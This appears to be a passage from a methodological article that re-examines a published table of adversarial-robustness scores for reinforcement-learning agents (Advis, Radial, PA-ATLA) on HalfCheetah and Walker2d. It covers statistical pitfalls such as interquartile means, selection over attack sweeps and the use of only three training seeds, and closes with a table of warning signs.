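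A reader needs the number of episodes and the other nine averages to correct for the bias, the threshold to rerun the attack, and the cap on strikes to compare the agent with another. The sentence also leaves out the return without an attack, so a reader can't tell whether the "robust" agent lost 2 points or 200.

### Auditing a published results table

In the Advis paper, Andam and colleagues report much more than this, including the budget for each task, the complete grids for their three types of attack, and the number of episodes. For each defence, their main table lists the lowest score under each type of attack, with a standard deviation. The last column, "Best Attack", repeats the lowest of the three scores but omits the standard deviation. Each entry is the lowest interquartile mean that any attacker of that type achieved over 1,000 episodes, but they describe the entries as "minimal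 episodic reward", which a reader could mistake for the return in the worst episode.

They don't report which setting produced each minimum, so readers can't check whether it was at the edge of the grid. They also give no fresh-episode estimates or confidence limits. But the standard deviations are enough for a rough check of the leads. Advis has the highest worst-case score on both HalfCheetah, the running task, and Walker2d, the two-legged walking task. The runners-up are Radial and PA-ATLA:

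| | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Advis, lowest score (standard deviation) | 4,111.2 (729) | 2,155.3 (1,463) |
| Runner-up, lowest score (standard deviation) | Radial, 4,028.1 (533) | PA-ATLA, 1,623.9 (1,286) |
| Lead of Advis | 83.1 | 531.4 |
| Standard error for Advis | 23.1 | 46.3 |
| Standard error for the runner-up | 16.9 | 40.7 |
| Standard error of the lead | 28.6 | 61.6 |
| Lead divided by its standard error | 2.9 | 8.6 |

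The last five rows are our own calculations. They treat all 1,000 episodes as independent and interquartile means as ordinary means, and they ignore that the sweep selected the attacks. On these assumptions, the Walker2d lead is large compared with episode noise. The HalfCheetah lead would also pass an ordinary significance test, but fairly small departures from the assumptions are enough to make it fail.

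The 1,000 episodes consist of 50 for each of 20 seeds. If $\rho$ is the correlation between episodes with the same seed, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1+49\rho$. A correlation of 0.025 would reduce the HalfCheetah lead to 1.96 standard errors, and a correlation of about 0.38 would do the same for Walker2d (own calculation). The true correlation may be close to zero, since a seed normally starts a stream of random numbers and each episode uses new ones. It could be estimated from the saved returns.

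The standard error of an interquartile mean also differs from that of an ordinary mean. It is about 9% larger for normally distributed returns, and in large samples it can be up to twice as large. Doubling the standard errors reduces the leads to 1.5 standard errors on HalfCheetah and 4.3 on Walker2d (own calculations).

The standard error can also be smaller, and Radial's results on HalfCheetah suggest that it is. Radial scored 4,053.8 without an attack and 4,028.1 under the strongest of 2,328 attackers, a drop of 26 points. If every average had an independent standard error of 16.9, noise alone would lower the minimum by nearly 60 points (own calculation). A few failed episodes may inflate the standard deviation but drop out of the interquartile mean, or all the attackers may have faced the same seeds.

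Allowing for selection separates the two leads most clearly. On HalfCheetah, the 95% lower limit for Advis is about 4,073 and the Bonferroni upper limit for Radial is about 4,097, so the published figures don't establish that Advis has the higher sweep minimum. On Walker2d, the lower limit for Advis is about 2,079 and the upper limit for PA-ATLA is about 1,790. (These are own calculations, which assume that every attacker's average is as precise as the one reported.)

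A fresh test could resolve the HalfCheetah comparison with fewer episodes per agent than the sweep used for a single attacker. If the evaluator ran about 930 new episodes for each agent under its own strongest attacker, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 83 points at the 5% level (own calculation).

Even if the lead is real, it is only 2% of the score. The attacks reduced Radial's normal return by less than 1% and Advis's, which was higher to begin with, by 14% (own calculations). Advis may still be the better choice, but someone who wants an agent that behaves almost the same under attack would choose Radial.

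Some leads in the appendix are even smaller. When Andam and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training algorithm, Advis scored 996.1 on the hopping task and SA-Reg scored 992.5. If each score again comes from 1,000 episodes, the lead is about 0.7 standard errors (own calculation). That is a tie, although Andam and colleagues count the hopping task among those on which Advis does best.

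Advis's lead on Walker2d is in interquartile means, and the published figures don't determine the ordinary means. For a given standard deviation, the ordinary mean can lie up to 0.58 standard deviations above or below the interquartile mean, which is 845 points for Advis and 742 for PA-ATLA (own calculations). If the two agents' returns are skewed in opposite directions, PA-ATLA could have the higher mean return.

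At least one agent in the table probably has strongly skewed returns. SA-Reg scores 401 on Walker2d, with a standard deviation of 2,097. If its return were 400 in 83% of episodes and 6,000 in the other 17%, the score and standard deviation would be almost the same, and the ordinary mean would be about 1,350 (own calculation). The interquartile mean leaves out the episodes in which the attack failed, so it makes such an agent look worse than the ordinary mean does.

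### What three training seeds leave unknown

All these calculations concern finished agents, but Andam and colleagues also claim that Advis is a better training method. They trained all agents with three random seeds but don't explain how the three seeds contribute to the main table.

Testing all six methods reportedly took 8,292 CPU-hours per task, exactly six times the 1,382 hours that the companion paper gives for one sweep of 2,328 attackers. Running the full sweep on each of three agents per method would have taken about 24,900 hours (own calculation). This suggests that either one agent per method faced the full sweep or the three agents shared the attackers between them. In the first case, the table doesn't show how scores differ between training runs. In the second, the lowest score may come from the weakest of the three agents, and the reader can't tell whether the attack was strong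 or the agent was weak.

If the scores are averages over three agents, the Walker2d lead is a significant difference between methods only if the standard deviation across each method's agents is below about 234 points. On HalfCheetah, it would have to be below about 37. Publishing the observed standard deviation would help, but three agents give only a rough estimate of it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it (own calculations, assuming normally distributed agent scores).

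The companion paper gives some reason to expect large differences. In it, Andam and colleagues test methods that adjust the weight on robustness during training to keep the estimated loss under attack within a chosen tolerance. For one of these methods, RaC-Radial, the lowest return on HalfCheetah under the Robust Sarsa attack was 888 at a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 at 20% and 3,769 at 50%. Only repeated runs at each tolerance could show whether the tolerance really has such an irregular effect or one training run went badly.

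Comparing these results with the companion paper's main table also shows how the researchers chose their settings. For RaC-Radial and a related method, RaC-SA, all six Robust Sarsa scores in the main table match the highest score among the three tolerances for that task. At a fixed tolerance of 20%, which Andam and colleagues describe as the most consistent, RaC-SA would have scored 4,435 instead of 4,802 on HalfCheetah and 4,564 instead of 4,858 on Walker2d. Choosing a setting for each task is legitimate if a user could do the same, but the user would have to run the attacks too. Readers can therefore check a sensitivity table for signs of selection.

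### Warning signs

The direction of error in this table refers to the defended system's score. "Too high" means the system looks more robust than it is.

| Warning sign | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives a minimum but no results for the other settings | Either direction | Ask for the average and standard error at every setting |
| The most damaging setting is at the edge of the grid | Too high | Extend the grid until the score stops falling |
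| The sweep covers only one type of attack | Too high | Add a different type, such as a learned adversary |
| The evaluator took the attack settings from work on another defence | Too high | Tune the attack against this defence |
| Each learned attacker had only one training run | Too high | Train the strongest settings again with new seeds |
| The score rises when the budget grows | Too high at the larger budget | Rerun the strongest attack from the smaller budget |
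| There are many settings, few episodes at each, and similar averages | Too low | Run the selected setting on fresh episodes |
| The evaluator took the minimum within each episode of a random task | Too low for an attacker with one attempt | Average over episodes first, then take the minimum |
| The attack setting changes with a condition the attacker can't observe | Too low | Find the best single setting over all conditions |
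| Some settings use more than the permitted budget | Too low | Build the cap into the attack and rerun every setting |
| The score is an interquartile mean over episodes | Too high if a minority of episodes fail, too low if a minority succeed | Calculate the ordinary mean from the saved returns |
| The developer kept the version of the defence with the best sweep minimum | Too high | Test that version with new attackers and new episodes |
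| One defence faced a larger sweep than the other | Too high for the defence with the smaller sweep, relative to the other | Run the missing settings, then test both on fresh episodes |
| A plus-or-minus figure has no label | None in the score, but readers may misjudge its precision | Find out whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error |
| The claim is about a training method, but the error bars cover only episodes | Either direction, with error bars that are too narrow | Train more agents and calculate the standard error over agents |
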